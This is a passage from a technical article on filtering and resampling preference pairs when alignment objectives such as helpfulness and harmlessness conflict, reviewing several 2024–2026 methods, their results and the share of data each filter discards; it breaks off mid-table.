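Dropping either helpfulness or harmlessness from the test lowered the model's score on that objective and raised its score on the other. Truthfulness barely changed. Each added condition leaves fewer pairs to choose from, so protecting helpfulness lowers the harmlessness score even when every remaining pair satisfies both conditions.

The last option is to keep a few conflicting pairs. Xu and colleagues tested this by mixing mildly inconsistent pairs into the RCS data. With a 10% share of these pairs, the helpful win rate rose from 71.13% to 73.04% and the harmless rate fell from 84.42% to 82.11%. At 20%, the helpful win rate reached 74.28%, but the harmless rate fell to 75.00%.

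### Training on consistent pairs alone

Those results combine the effects of filtering and new responses. Xu and colleagues also tested filtering separately, using only existing pairs. They first trained a Llama-3 model for harmlessness on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then trained copies of that model for helpfulness on a second dataset, using either all the pairs, only the consistent pairs, or only the inconsistent pairs.

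The harmless rate is the share of answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, that the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B judges safe. The helpful win rate is the share of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark in which GPT-4o, instructed to ignore any harm, prefers the model's answer to that of the supervised fine-tuned model. The table adds two rows from later in the same paper, one for the fine-tuned model and one for training on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs.

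| Model | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 46.73 | 50.00 |
| After harmlessness training | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| Then helpfulness, all pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| Then helpfulness, consistent pairs | 90.96 | 43.35 |
| Then helpfulness, inconsistent pairs | 43.12 | 74.12 |
| Then helpfulness, all pairs plus harmlessness pairs | 76.53 | 63.72 |

The main text names UltraFeedback as the dataset for the helpfulness step, but Appendix B names HelpSteer2 while citing the UltraFeedback paper. The dataset was probably UltraFeedback, because the all-pairs result (56.53 and 72.29) matches the result reported later for UltraFeedback, while the HelpSteer2 result is 71.24 and 60.24. The later UltraFeedback runs use 10,000 randomly sampled instances, so the consistent subset was probably some fraction of 10,000 pairs.

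Training on all pairs lowered the model's harmlessness by 34 points. Training on inconsistent pairs lowered it by 47, leaving the model slightly less safe than before it had any harmlessness training. Training on consistent pairs raised harmlessness by 0.58 points. Xu and colleagues describe this last result as an improvement on both objectives, but AdvBench has 520 prompts, so the gain in harmlessness amounts to three more safe answers and is more fairly described as no change.

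The gain in helpfulness is probably real but small. Training on consistent pairs raised the win rate by 7.45 points, about a fifth of the 36.39-point gain from training on all pairs. With a win rate of 43.35%, the model still lost to the supervised fine-tuned model more often than it won, so helpfulness training on filtered data had not made up for the helpfulness lost in harmlessness training.

Filtering was also not strictly better than the simplest alternative, which is to mix the old harmlessness pairs into the new data. Mixing produced a model that was 14 points less harmless but 20 points more helpful than the filtered one. Among the four models that went through helpfulness training, greater helpfulness came with lower harmlessness, so none dominates another. The filtered model was the most harmless and least helpful of the four.

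### Is the loss of helpfulness only a matter of size?

Xu and colleagues suggest that the consistent subset did poorly on helpfulness because it was smaller. They don't report the size of either subset or include a control trained on a random subset of the same size.

Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The inconsistent subset was also smaller than the full dataset, yet the model trained on it was the most helpful. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), training on a random 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4's, from 7.08% to 14.72%. This was nearly as much as training on all the pairs, which raised it to 15.18%. The random subset still held about 19,000 pairs, though, so the result is weaker evidence about subsets of fewer than 10,000.

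The consistent pairs may also have carried a weaker helpfulness signal. If the most helpful answers tend to be the riskier ones, filtering for harmlessness removes the pairs with the widest helpfulness gaps. An ablation of RCS on HelpSteer2 suggests that the gap matters: picking a consistent pair at random for each prompt gave a helpful win rate of 55.04%, against 62.85% for picking the one with the widest helpfulness gap.

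The missing control also makes the harmlessness result less certain. A model trained on little data stays close to its starting point, as the filtered model did on both measures, so some of its harmlessness may reflect less training. The kind of pair clearly matters, because dataset size can't explain why training on inconsistent pairs did more damage than training on the full dataset that contains them. But it remains unclear how much of the 34-point difference in harmlessness between the consistent subset and the full dataset comes from consistency.

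### A second test, with a cosine score

Another team, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, found a much smaller loss of helpfulness. Their filter computes the reward gap on each objective, divides it by the standard deviation of that objective's rewards, and collects the results in a vector **g**. The value-consistency score is the cosine of the angle between **g** and the vector (1, 1, …, 1), which stands for equal gains on all *n* objectives:

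$$\text{VC} = \frac{\sum_{j} g_j}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}}$$

The filter keeps pairs whose score reaches a threshold τ. With two objectives, setting τ to cos 45° ≈ 0.707 gives the dominance filter, because a gap vector within 45° of the diagonal has no negative component. Setting τ to 0 keeps every pair whose gaps have a non-negative sum, and setting it to −0.707 removes only pairs in which the chosen response is worse on both objectives.

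The ablation used τ = 0.7, so a chosen response could trail on one objective by at most about a hundredth of its lead on the other. The team trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons of dialogues with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Reward models then scored the answers:

| Training data | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −0.269 | −0.518 |
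| All helpfulness pairs | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| Filtered helpfulness pairs | 2.095 | 0.116 |
| All harmlessness pairs | −1.619 | 1.115 |
| Filtered harmlessness pairs | 1.248 | 0.710 |

Filtering kept 90% of the helpfulness gain over the base model and turned a large loss of harmlessness into a modest gain. In the harmlessness data, it kept 75% of the harmlessness gain, and helpfulness rose instead of falling.

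Several differences could explain why this filter reduced helpfulness so much less than the one on UltraFeedback. Anthropic-HH is far larger, so more pairs should remain. The helpfulness training also started from a base model, so there was no earlier harmlessness training to undo. And reward models did both the filtering and the grading, so the grades may favour qualities the filter selected for. GPT-4 also compared answers, but only for the complete method, not for models trained on the filtered pairs alone.

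The complete method combines the two filtered models as a DPO soup, which scored 2.199 on helpfulness and 0.568 on harmlessness, better on both than the model trained on filtered helpfulness pairs. The theory in *VC-Soup* explains why filtering should make averaging easier. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' parameter changes and λ is the weight on the first, then the loss of the averaged model is at most

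$$\lambda \mathcal{L}_1 + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_2 + \tfrac12\lambda(1-\lambda)\,L_H\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

where ℒ₁ and ℒ₂ are the two models' losses and *L_H* limits how sharply the loss can curve. The last term shrinks as the models move closer together, and the experiments confirmed that filtering brings them closer. But two identical models would have no averaging penalty and no steerability either. Raising τ moved the Pareto front outward and also made it shorter.

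With more than two objectives, the cosine rule and the dominance filter can disagree about which pairs to keep. Gaps of (2, 2, −0.4) have a cosine of 0.73 and pass a threshold of 0.7, although the rejected response is better on the third objective. Gaps of (3, 0.1, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.62 and fail, although the chosen response is better on all three. The cosine also ignores the overall size of the gaps. A pair with gaps of (0.01, 0.01), which may be pure noise, gets the maximum of 1, while a pair with gaps of (3, 1) gets 0.89.

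### Preference divergence

Zhang and colleagues rank pairs by how strongly the other objectives support the label, and keep a fixed share from the top. In their setting, each pair has a label for only one of κ objectives. An annotator might judge one pair for truthfulness and the next for helpfulness, which is easier than judging everything at once. For a pair *z* with a label for objective *k*, the preference divergence is

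$$\text{PD}(z) = -\sum_{k' \neq k}\big[r_{k'}(x,y_w) - r_{k'}(x,y_l)\big]$$

The more negative the value, the more the other objectives agree with the label. The formula comes from Zhang and colleagues' DFPO loss, −log σ(κ*m* + PD), where *m* is the DPO margin. DFPO is MODPO with equal weights. Selection uses a cut-off instead of MODPO's gradual downweighting of conflicting pairs, and ordinary DPO then trains on the selected pairs.

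With two objectives, a negative PD means that the chosen response wins on both, so keeping the pairs with the most negative values amounts to a dominance filter with a margin. With more objectives, large wins on some can outweigh a loss on another. Suppose a pair has a truthfulness label, and its gaps on the other three objectives are 1, 1 and −0.3. Its PD is −1.7, so despite the conflict it ranks above a pair with gaps of 0.3 on all three, which has no conflict and a PD of −0.9.

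Zhang and colleagues prove that selecting the most negative values minimises both an upper and a lower bound on the DFPO loss. But minimising both bounds doesn't guarantee the lowest loss, and the proof assumes that the trained model reaches the same range of margins whichever pairs it trains on, so the experiments are better evidence.

#### Estimating the missing scores

Each pair has only one label, so the other gaps have to come from reward models. Zhang and colleagues use a small proxy, Llama-3.2-3B, trained on 30% of the preference data, with a different system prompt for each objective. They divide each objective's gaps by the 98th percentile of their absolute values and clip the results to between −1 and 1, so that no objective dominates the sum just because its scores vary more.

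Reward models also tend to favour long answers, and a filter built on them would pass that bias on to the trained model. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues sample the proxy's training pairs so that the longer response wins in closer to half of them. They also subtract a penalty, ρ times the difference in length, from the reward gap, both in the proxy's training loss and in its final estimate. With ρ = 0.001, the gap shrinks by 0.3 when the chosen response is 300 tokens longer.

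This second correction raised the win rate from 11.70% to 13.81% with Qwen2.5-7B as the model in training. In principle, it should have no effect, because a fully flexible network could add ρ per token to its rewards during training, and the subtraction in the final estimate would then remove exactly that amount. The correction presumably works because the proxy trains for only one epoch and doesn't reach that solution.

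#### Results with 30% of the data

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on 63,452 pairs built from UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's own liking for long answers.

| Training data | Share of pairs | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | – | 7.08 | 14.00 |
| All pairs, single-objective labels | 100% | 15.18 | 21.14 |
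| All pairs, relabelled by average rating | 100% | 16.63 | 22.21 |
| All pairs, DFPO loss | 100% | 19.42 | 24.73 |
| Random selection | 30% | 14.72 | 19.56 |
| Selection by one general reward model | 30% | 19.64 | 23.34 |
| Lowest PD, from UltraFeedback's ratings | 30% | 18.85 | 25.38 |
| Lowest PD, from proxy reward models | 30% | 21.00 | 26.11 |

Training on the selected 30% of pairs scored five points higher on the length-controlled measure than training on the full dataset. It took 18.6 GPU hours, including selection, compared with 33.6 for the full dataset. On HelpSteer, training on half of the pairs gave 12.13%, compared with 9.97% for the full dataset.

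Much of this gain seems to come from removing doubtful labels in general, rather than from handling conflicts between objectives. Keeping only the pairs whose labels matched the predictions of a single reward model, trained on all the labels together, achieved 58% of the improvement over random selection on the length-controlled measure and 78% on the plain win rate. DFPO also did well on the full, unfiltered dataset.

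Inexpensive reward models, used as proxies for ratings, evidently work about as well in the filter as complete ratings. On HelpSteer, where people gave the ratings, length-controlled win rates were nearly equal, at 12.41% for ratings and 12.13% for proxies. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the ratings, the proxies did slightly better with Llama and much better with Qwen (22.17% against 17.03%).

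Training on the pairs with the highest PD produced a model about as bad as the one before preference training, and a worse one when the data contained more conflicts. The same happened in a private application at the shopping platform Taobao, where a model writes sales scripts for live streams. A score of 1 there means that a model wins and loses equally often against the supervised fine-tuned model. Training on the half of the data with the lowest PD gave a score of 1.53, compared with 1.33 for the full dataset and 0.93 for the half with the highest PD.

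### If the conflict is not a mistake

Zhang and colleagues assume that every pair has a correct overall ranking. They define a conflict as a label for one objective that contradicts this ranking, and they attribute conflicts mainly to poor data quality, not to inherent trade-offs. This is reasonable for the four objectives in UltraFeedback. An answer can follow instructions and be truthful, honest and helpful at the same time, so a single label that contradicts the others may well be an error.

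The way Zhang and colleagues built their datasets makes training on a conflicting pair resemble training on a reversed label. Each pair contains the response with the highest average rating and a randomly chosen alternative, and the label follows one randomly chosen objective. If that objective disagrees with the average, the response with the lower average is labeled as the chosen one. It is therefore unsurprising that more conflicts did more harm. When the share of conflicts rose from 10% to 30%, the length-controlled win rate after training on the full dataset fell from 21.14% to 16.44%, while the rate after training on the pairs with the lowest PD fell only from 26.11% to 24.71%.

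Helpfulness and harmlessness, by contrast, can conflict even when the labels are correct, and the right ranking then depends on how the two are weighted. PD weights all objectives equally for every user. In the sibling example, it would rank the informative answer A above the cautious answer C for everyone, and treat the real preference of someone who values harmlessness far more as noise.

Ranking by PD could also change what a model learns from a dataset. In helpfulness pairs with harmlessness as the only other objective, the pairs with the lowest PD are those in which the chosen response is much safer. If a developer kept only the 30% of pairs with the lowest PD, a model trained on them would mostly learn caution, even though the pairs were labeled for helpfulness.

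The experiments can't show whether this happens, because neither public dataset includes harmlessness ratings, and AlpacaEval 2 gives one overall verdict with no way to weight objectives differently. Zhang and colleagues call the equal weighting a limitation and suggest unequal weights, or a focus on the worst objective, as future work.

### Choosing the response with the better weak side

In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) do focus on the worst objective. For each turn in a conversation, they sample eight candidate responses, and a fixed judge model scores each from 0 to 1 on progress with the task and on emotional quality. They rank the candidates by the lower of their two scores, breaking ties by the sum. The top candidate becomes the chosen response and the bottom one becomes the rejected response. They drop turns in which the lower scores of these two responses differ by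 less than 0.25.

Because MINT compares responses by their lowest score, a response with scores of (0.6, 0.6) would beat one with (0.9, 0.2), although it is worse on the first objective. A dominance filter would discard that pair. MINT can train on it because it assumes that a surplus on one objective can't make up for a shortfall on the other. The rule never contradicts dominance, since a response that is at least as good on both objectives can't have a lower minimum.

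But MINT needs the two scales to be comparable. If the judge became stricter about emotional quality and halved all those scores, the first response would have (0.6, 0.3) and the second (0.9, 0.1). A different adjustment could reverse the choice. Dominance compares scores only within an objective, so rescaling them doesn't change the result as long as their order stays the same. PD and the value-consistency score add up gaps across objectives, so they are also sensitive to scale, which is why both methods normalise them.

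On a dataset of emotional-support conversations, Tu and colleagues raised the average of the lower of the two objectives' scores from 0.37 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.64, and both objectives improved. In price negotiations, where the base model was already fairly balanced, the lower score rose from 0.583 to 0.657. The advantage over the base model shrank as the negotiations went on and was gone by the eighth turn.

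The same judge chose the training pairs and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. Tu and colleagues also didn't train a model on pairs chosen by the sum of the scores, or on dominant pairs only, so their results show that choosing by the weaker objective can work, but not that it works better than those rules.

### Changing the objectives instead of the pairs

An earlier project, *Hummer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), tried to reduce conflict by choosing objectives that compete less. GPT-4 examined 400 pairs from UltraFeedback, named 37 qualities on which the responses differed, and condensed these to six: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. GPT-4 then scored every pair in the dataset on all six, and each pair went to the objective with the largest gap between the two responses. A stricter version, Hummer-F, drops pairs whose gap is below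 0.5 and keeps about 80% of the data.

Wu and colleagues measure conflict through its effect on training. They train a reward model on all the objectives, continue training a copy on just one, and record how far the copy's accuracy falls on each of the others. They square these falls, counting gains as zero, and average them. They repeat this for every objective and average the results to get the dataset's score. For example, if extra training on the accuracy objective lowered performance on depth by 4 points and raised it on tone by 2, the average over depth and tone would be (16 + 0)/2 = 8.

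This can detect interference that a filter misses, such as harm that spreads from one prompt to another. But it describes the dataset as a whole, so it can't identify which pairs to remove. Sorting pairs by their largest gap also leaves conflicts within them. For example, the six objectives include depth and conciseness, and the deeper response in a pair will often be less concise.

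## How much data does the filter discard?

The table lists conflict rates, meaning the share of response pairs on which the objectives disagree. Researchers have reported rates from under 3% to over 77%, in one case for the same ratings of the same responses.

| Dataset | Objectives | Scores from | Conflict rate (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Three objectives | People | 11.86 | Li and colleagues |
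| HelpSteer | Four objectives | People | 15.89 | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | All five objectives | People | 17.94 | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness | People | 2.7 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, coherence | People | 6.7 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, complexity | People | 20.2 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, verbosity (longer is better) | People | 22.6 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
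| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, verbosity (shorter is better) | People | 77.4 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness, instruction-following | GPT-4 | 16.4 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness, honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness, truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| UltraFeedback | Single objectives against the overall preference | GPT-4 | Nearly 30 | Zhang and colleagues |
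| BeaverTails | Helpfulness, harmlessness | People | 53.83 | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness, harmlessness | People and a model | 60 | Xu and colleagues |

Two rows use other definitions. For HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues counted every pair that fails reward consistency, including ties. For UltraFeedback, Zhang and colleagues compared single objectives with the overall preference. If the overall preference is the average of the four ratings, this picks out the same pairs as comparing the objectives with one another, apart from ties. If it is a separate score, it could contradict all four ratings, so the two methods could pick out different pairs.

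Li and colleagues conclude that conflicts are too common for developers to simply discard them. The worry is fair for BeaverTails, where a filter would remove more than half of the pairs, but HelpSteer would lose a modest 18%. And the best models Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback used only 30% of the pairs.

### Why the rates differ so much

How much data the filter discards depends mostly on the choice of objectives. People who rate an answer as more helpful nearly always rate it as more correct too, but often not as more complex or more detailed. Only two pairs of objectives in the table conflict more often than they agree: helpfulness with harmlessness, and helpfulness with brevity.

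The share of pairs discarded depends just as much on the preferred direction of each objective. A filter for helpful, detailed answers would keep 77.4% of these pairs, and one for helpful, concise answers would keep the other 22.6%. The two verbosity rates add up to 100% because Tsoi and Dönmez dropped ties, so reversing one objective swaps agreements and conflicts.

Ties probably explain an apparent contradiction in the HelpSteer figures. The conflict rate is 17.94% for all five objectives and 22.6% for helpfulness and verbosity alone, but adding objectives to a fixed set of pairs can only add conflicts, so the first rate should be at least as high as the second. Suppose 30 of 100 pairs tie on helpfulness or verbosity, and 16 of the other 70 conflict. The conflict rate is 23% if the ties are excluded from the total and 16% if they are included. Tsoi and Dönmez excluded ties, and Li and colleagues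 may have included them.

The two teams may also have used different pairs. When Li and colleagues prepared HelpSteer for training on correctness and verbosity, they removed texts longer than 512 tokens and all pairs that tied on either objective. This left only 970 pairs for training and 216 for validation.

Reward models cause the opposite problem, because their scores almost never tie. If two answers to a cooking question are both harmless, a person will probably rate them equally, while a reward model may put one ahead by 0.01. When that difference is random, it contradicts the helpfulness label half the time. This noise can push a conflict rate towards 50% but not past it, so it can't explain the 60% for HelpSteer2. The harmlessness scores for that dataset must systematically favour the less helpful response, possibly because the harmlessness model learned from safety data, where the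 cautious answer usually wins, and applies the same preference to ordinary prompts.

Rating bias can also make objectives agree when they shouldn't. Tsoi and Dönmez suspect that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback follow response length more closely than the human ratings in HelpSteer do. If GPT-4 rates the longer answer higher for honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, the conflict rate falls, even though the longer answer may not be better on any of them.

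Human error pulls the rate towards 50% as well, from either side. Let *c* be the true conflict rate, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the probabilities that the label for each objective is wrong. If the errors are independent, the measured rate *c*′ satisfies

$$1-2c' = (1-2c)(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

The crowdworkers' agreement of just over 60% in BeaverTails corresponds to error rates of about 25% for helpfulness labels and 27% for harmlessness labels. Putting these rates and the measured 53.83% into the formula gives a true conflict rate of about two thirds. This estimate is rough because people make more mistakes on close pairs than on clear ones. Still, when the true rate is above one half, errors hide more real conflicts than they create false ones.

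### How the loss grows with the number of objectives

Take *K* objectives that are independent of one another and never tie. The first objective favours one of the two responses. Each of the other *K* − 1 objectives has a 50% chance of favouring the same one, so the share of pairs without conflict is

$$S = \left(\tfrac12\right)^{K-1} = 2^{1-K}$$

The share of pairs that the filter keeps is 50% for two objectives, 6.25% for five and about 0.006% for 15. The formula assumes that the developer can label whichever response dominates as chosen. If the label comes from an unrelated overall verdict, the dominant response is labelled as rejected in half of these pairs, and the filter discards those too.

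Real objectives are rarely independent. The formula predicts conflict rates of 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% for three, four and five objectives, while the measured rates for HelpSteer are between 12% and 18%.

For two objectives, there is a simple formula that includes correlation. For each objective, take the gap between the two responses' scores, and assume that the gaps follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation ρ. After rescaling, you can draw each pair as a point in a plane whose direction from the origin is completely random. Each objective is then an arrow in that plane, and it favours the first response whenever the point lies on the arrow's side of the origin. The angle between the two arrows is arccos ρ. The objectives disagree only when the point falls into one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle, so the conflict rate is arccos(ρ)/π. The share that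 survives is

$$S = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The filter keeps 86% of pairs when the correlation is 0.9, 67% when it is 0.5 and only 33% when it is −0.5. The formula can also be used to calculate the correlation from the conflict rate. The rate in BeaverTails corresponds to a correlation of −0.12 and the one in HelpSteer2 to −0.31, so even mild opposition between helpfulness and harmlessness removes more than half of the data. The three UltraFeedback rates correspond to correlations between 0.82 and 0.87.

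The correlation has to describe gaps between responses to the same prompt, as judged by the scorer that supplies the labels. Tsoi and Dönmez instead generated one answer per prompt with a fine-tuned model, scored the answers with a reward model and correlated the scores across prompts. They found a correlation of 0.095 between helpfulness and complexity on HelpSteer, which the formula would convert to a conflict rate of 47%, more than twice the 20.2% in the human labels. On UltraFeedback, their correlations give conflict rates of 16%, 17% and 20%, which are close to the measured rates, possibly by chance.

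Correlation matters even more when there are many objectives. Suppose each gap is the sum of a part that all objectives share, such as general quality, and a part specific to that objective, with both parts equally variable. The gaps on any two objectives then have a correlation of 0.5. The first response wins on every objective if the shared part exceeds the negative of every specific part. The shared part must then be the largest of *K* + 1 interchangeable random numbers, which has probability 1/(*K* + 1). The second response is equally likely to win on every objective, so the filter keeps 2/(*K* + 1) of the pairs.

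| Objectives | Surviving pairs, independent | Surviving pairs, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 33% |
| 15 | 0.006% | 12.5% |

### What ties cost

Ties reduce the yield of a strict filter and raise that of a Pareto filter. If each objective ties with probability *t* and the objectives are independent, the surviving shares are

$$S_{\text{strict}} = 2\left(\frac{1-t}{2}\right)^{K}, \qquad S_{\text{Pareto}} = 2\left[\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right)^{K} - t^{K}\right]$$

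The subtraction removes pairs that tie on every objective. With five objectives that each tie 20% of the time, the strict rule keeps 2% of pairs and the Pareto rule keeps 15%.

The difference between Pareto and strict dominance is largest for pass/fail scores. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) give the example of three programs, each run on three tests. The first passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. The first dominates the third, and the second conflicts with both. Strict dominance would order none of these pairs, because it requires one program to pass every test and the other to fail every test. If each program has an independent 50% chance of passing each of three tests, the Pareto rule can order 59% of pairs and the strict rule 3%.

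In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that proposed reward consistency, report real counts from a reinforcement learning experiment. Their model learns to call software tools and writes four responses to each prompt. Each response receives one reward for correct tool calls and another for the length of its reasoning, up to 512 words.

The method they set out to improve already has a conflict filter, but it removes single responses instead of pairs. It compares each response with its group's average and drops the response if it is above average on one reward and below average on another. Suppose the four responses have these rewards:

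| Response | Correctness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.4 |
| Q | 1 | 0.3 |
| R | 0 | 0.9 |
| S | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The filter removes P and Q because they are above average on correctness but below average on length, and it removes R and S because they are the reverse. But P scores higher than Q on both rewards, so that pair passes even a strict Pareto test. R ties with S on correctness and scores higher on length, so that pair passes a Pareto test but not a strict one.

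Over 200 training steps with two rewards, the filter removed 35,937 responses, about 9% of those the model generated. Of these, 88.42% had a consistent dominance relation with at least one of the three other responses to the same prompt. Among all removed responses, 44% were only dominated by others, 14% only dominated others, and 31% did both. A response that conflicts with its group's average can therefore still supply a clean preference pair, most often as the rejected response. When Xu, Chen and colleagues added a third reward for correct formatting, the filter removed 58,689 responses, of which 86.67% had a consistent dominance relation.

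Among pairs with at least one removed response, Xu, Chen and colleagues counted 52,421 cases of Pareto dominance but only 6,374 of strict dominance. The other 46,047 cases, or 88%, involve a tie. In 16,818 of these, the responses are equally long but one is more correct, so the strict rule discards useful information. In the remaining 29,229, the responses are equally correct but one has longer reasoning. These pairs only teach the model to reason at greater length, so their value depends on how much the developer wants longer reasoning.

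Training on the Pareto pairs led to 64.99% accuracy on a tool-call benchmark, compared with 63.48% for the strict pairs. The difference is nine of 597 questions in a single training run, so it is weak evidence that the extra pairs help.

### What happened with 15 objectives

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the lowest yield, in *STAGE*. They compared training on reward-consistent pairs with their own method, which introduces objectives gradually during reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts and kept comparisons in which the chosen response was at least as good on all 15 objectives, which include accuracy, creativity, candor and numerical sensitivity. They call this filtering strict, although their definition allows ties. Fewer than 2,000 training samples remained after the filter and some further sampling constraints that they don't specify.

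Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so the filter had 2.4 million pairs to choose from. The formulas above give the number that should survive under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of pairs | Expected surviving pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent objectives, no ties | 0.006% | About 150 |
| Independent objectives, 20% ties | 0.09% | About 2,300 |
| Independent objectives, 50% ties | 2.7% | About 64,000 |
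| Correlation of 0.5, no ties | 12.5% | 300,000 |

The filter kept up to 14 times as many samples as the first row gives for independent objectives. Ties alone could produce this difference, so it doesn't show that the objectives are positively correlated. The AI judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and two scores drawn from the same distribution over five values tie at least 20% of the time, or more often if the judge favours some values. The second row is therefore the lowest count that independent objectives should give if all the responses to a prompt come from one model.

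Seen this way, the yield is surprisingly low. If the filter kept only one pair per prompt, as RCS does, the total could just about have fallen below 2,000, because some of the 2,300 pairs would have shared a prompt. But if the judge gave many ties, or if responses that did well on one objective tended to do well on the others, most prompts should have had at least one usable pair. Either some of the 15 objectives work against each other, or the unspecified constraints removed many pairs that had passed the dominance test. The published count is consistent with both explanations.

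Irrelevant objectives may also have contributed to the loss. Tong and colleagues point out that a math question can't test ethical compliance, and they had a model mark which objectives each prompt could test. They used these marks to balance their selection of prompts, but the filter still required dominance on all 15 objectives. If the judge gives both answers to a math question the same ethics score, that objective doesn't affect whether the pair passes. But if the judge's scores on irrelevant objectives vary at random and tie 20% of the time, each of those objectives removes about 40% of the pairs that would otherwise survive. Applying the test only to relevant objectives would avoid this loss.

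Tong and colleagues ultimately replaced the filtered data with 20,000 pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen response and a small model wrote the rejected one. Their reported benchmark scores for reward consistency come from these pairs, so the scores don't measure how well a dominance filter works.

### Which pairs and prompts disappear?

A random loss of half the data would be easy to accept, because the rest would still be a fair sample. But a dominance filter changes the mix of pairs, and the direction of the change depends on the correlation between the objectives. Under the same normal model, a pair whose helpfulness gap is *g* standard deviations survives a test on a second objective with probability

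$$P(\text{survives} \mid g) = \Phi\left(\frac{\rho\, g}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a correlation of 0.85, typical of the UltraFeedback objectives, a pair with a gap of half a standard deviation survives 79% of the time and one with a gap of two standard deviations almost always. The filter mostly removes close calls, where the labels are least reliable anyway.

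The pattern reverses at −0.31, the value for helpfulness and harmlessness on HelpSteer2. The filter keeps the pair with the small gap 44% of the time and the pair with the large gap only 26% of the time. It therefore removes the clearest examples of helpfulness most often, which supports the earlier suspicion that reward-consistent pairs carry a weaker helpfulness signal.

The filter also changes the mix of prompts. In a hypothetical dataset, 80% of the prompts are ordinary, with a conflict rate of 20%, and the rest are sensitive, with a conflict rate of 70%. The filter discards 30% of the data overall, and the share of sensitive prompts falls from 20% to under 9%. This effect is hard to avoid when the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, because requests for help with something dangerous often force a choice between the two, while requests for recipes rarely do.

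When harmlessness ratings are coarse, a strict filter also discards many pairs of good answers to ordinary questions, because both answers get the top rating. Yet a model could learn from these pairs to be more helpful without becoming less safe.

The more responses a prompt has, the less likely the filter is to discard it entirely. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, so discarding a pair also discards its prompt. UltraFeedback has four, which form six pairs, and the filter discards a prompt only if all six fail. With two independent objectives and no ties, this happens only when one objective ranks the four responses in exactly the reverse order of the other, which has a 1 in 24 chance.

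The tool-use experiment shows that a conflict filter can also remove correct answers with short reasoning while keeping those with long reasoning. In the setting with two rewards, 23% of the removed responses matched the reference tool calls exactly. A response with the right tool calls can't be below average on correctness, so the filter must have removed these because their reasoning was shorter than average.

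## Can sampling more responses replace the discarded pairs?

If a prompt has only two answers and the objectives disagree about which is better, a dominance filter discards the pair. But if a model writes eight more answers, there are 45 pairs to compare instead of one, and the objectives will probably agree on some of them. Xu and colleagues based Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS) on this idea, after finding that training on the consistent pairs in existing data produced a model that was safe but not very helpful.

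### How RCS builds a pair

1. The supervised fine-tuned model writes *n* new responses to a prompt from the dataset. In the main runs, *n* is 8.
2. The two original responses join them, which makes ten.
3. Reward models score all ten on every objective.
4. A program compares each response with every other and discards the comparisons that aren't reward-consistent.
5. From the rest, it keeps the pair with the widest gap. If the developer trains on one objective after another, this is the gap on the newest objective. If the developer trains on all objectives at once, it is the gap in the weighted sum of the scores.

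The original labels play no part after step 2, so a response that annotators rejected can become the chosen one.

Take the two conflicting answers about sibling marriage, A and C, and suppose a model writes two more, E and F:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C (original) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| E (new) | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| F (new) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A, C and E conflict with one another, but each strictly dominates F. Three of the six comparisons therefore survive, all with F as the rejected response. If helpfulness is the newest objective, RCS picks E over F, because their helpfulness gap of 0.5 is the widest. With equal weights, it picks A over F, and with 80% of the weight on harmlessness, it picks C over F. The developer's priorities still affect the data, even though every surviving pair is consistent.

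Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with a software developer who asks how to get the most out of OpenAI's GPT. The original chosen answer gives practical tips, while the new one also gives tips but adds a reminder to respect ethical guidelines. They present this as serving both harmlessness and helpfulness. The example also shows a weakness of scoring harmlessness on ordinary questions, because the question was harmless and the reminder may only make the answer longer.

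### How many samples are enough?

Multiplying the number of comparisons by 2^(1−*K*), the earlier formula for *K* independent objectives without ties, gives the average number of consistent comparisons per prompt:

| New responses | All comparisons | Consistent, 2 objectives | Consistent, 3 objectives | Consistent, 4 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
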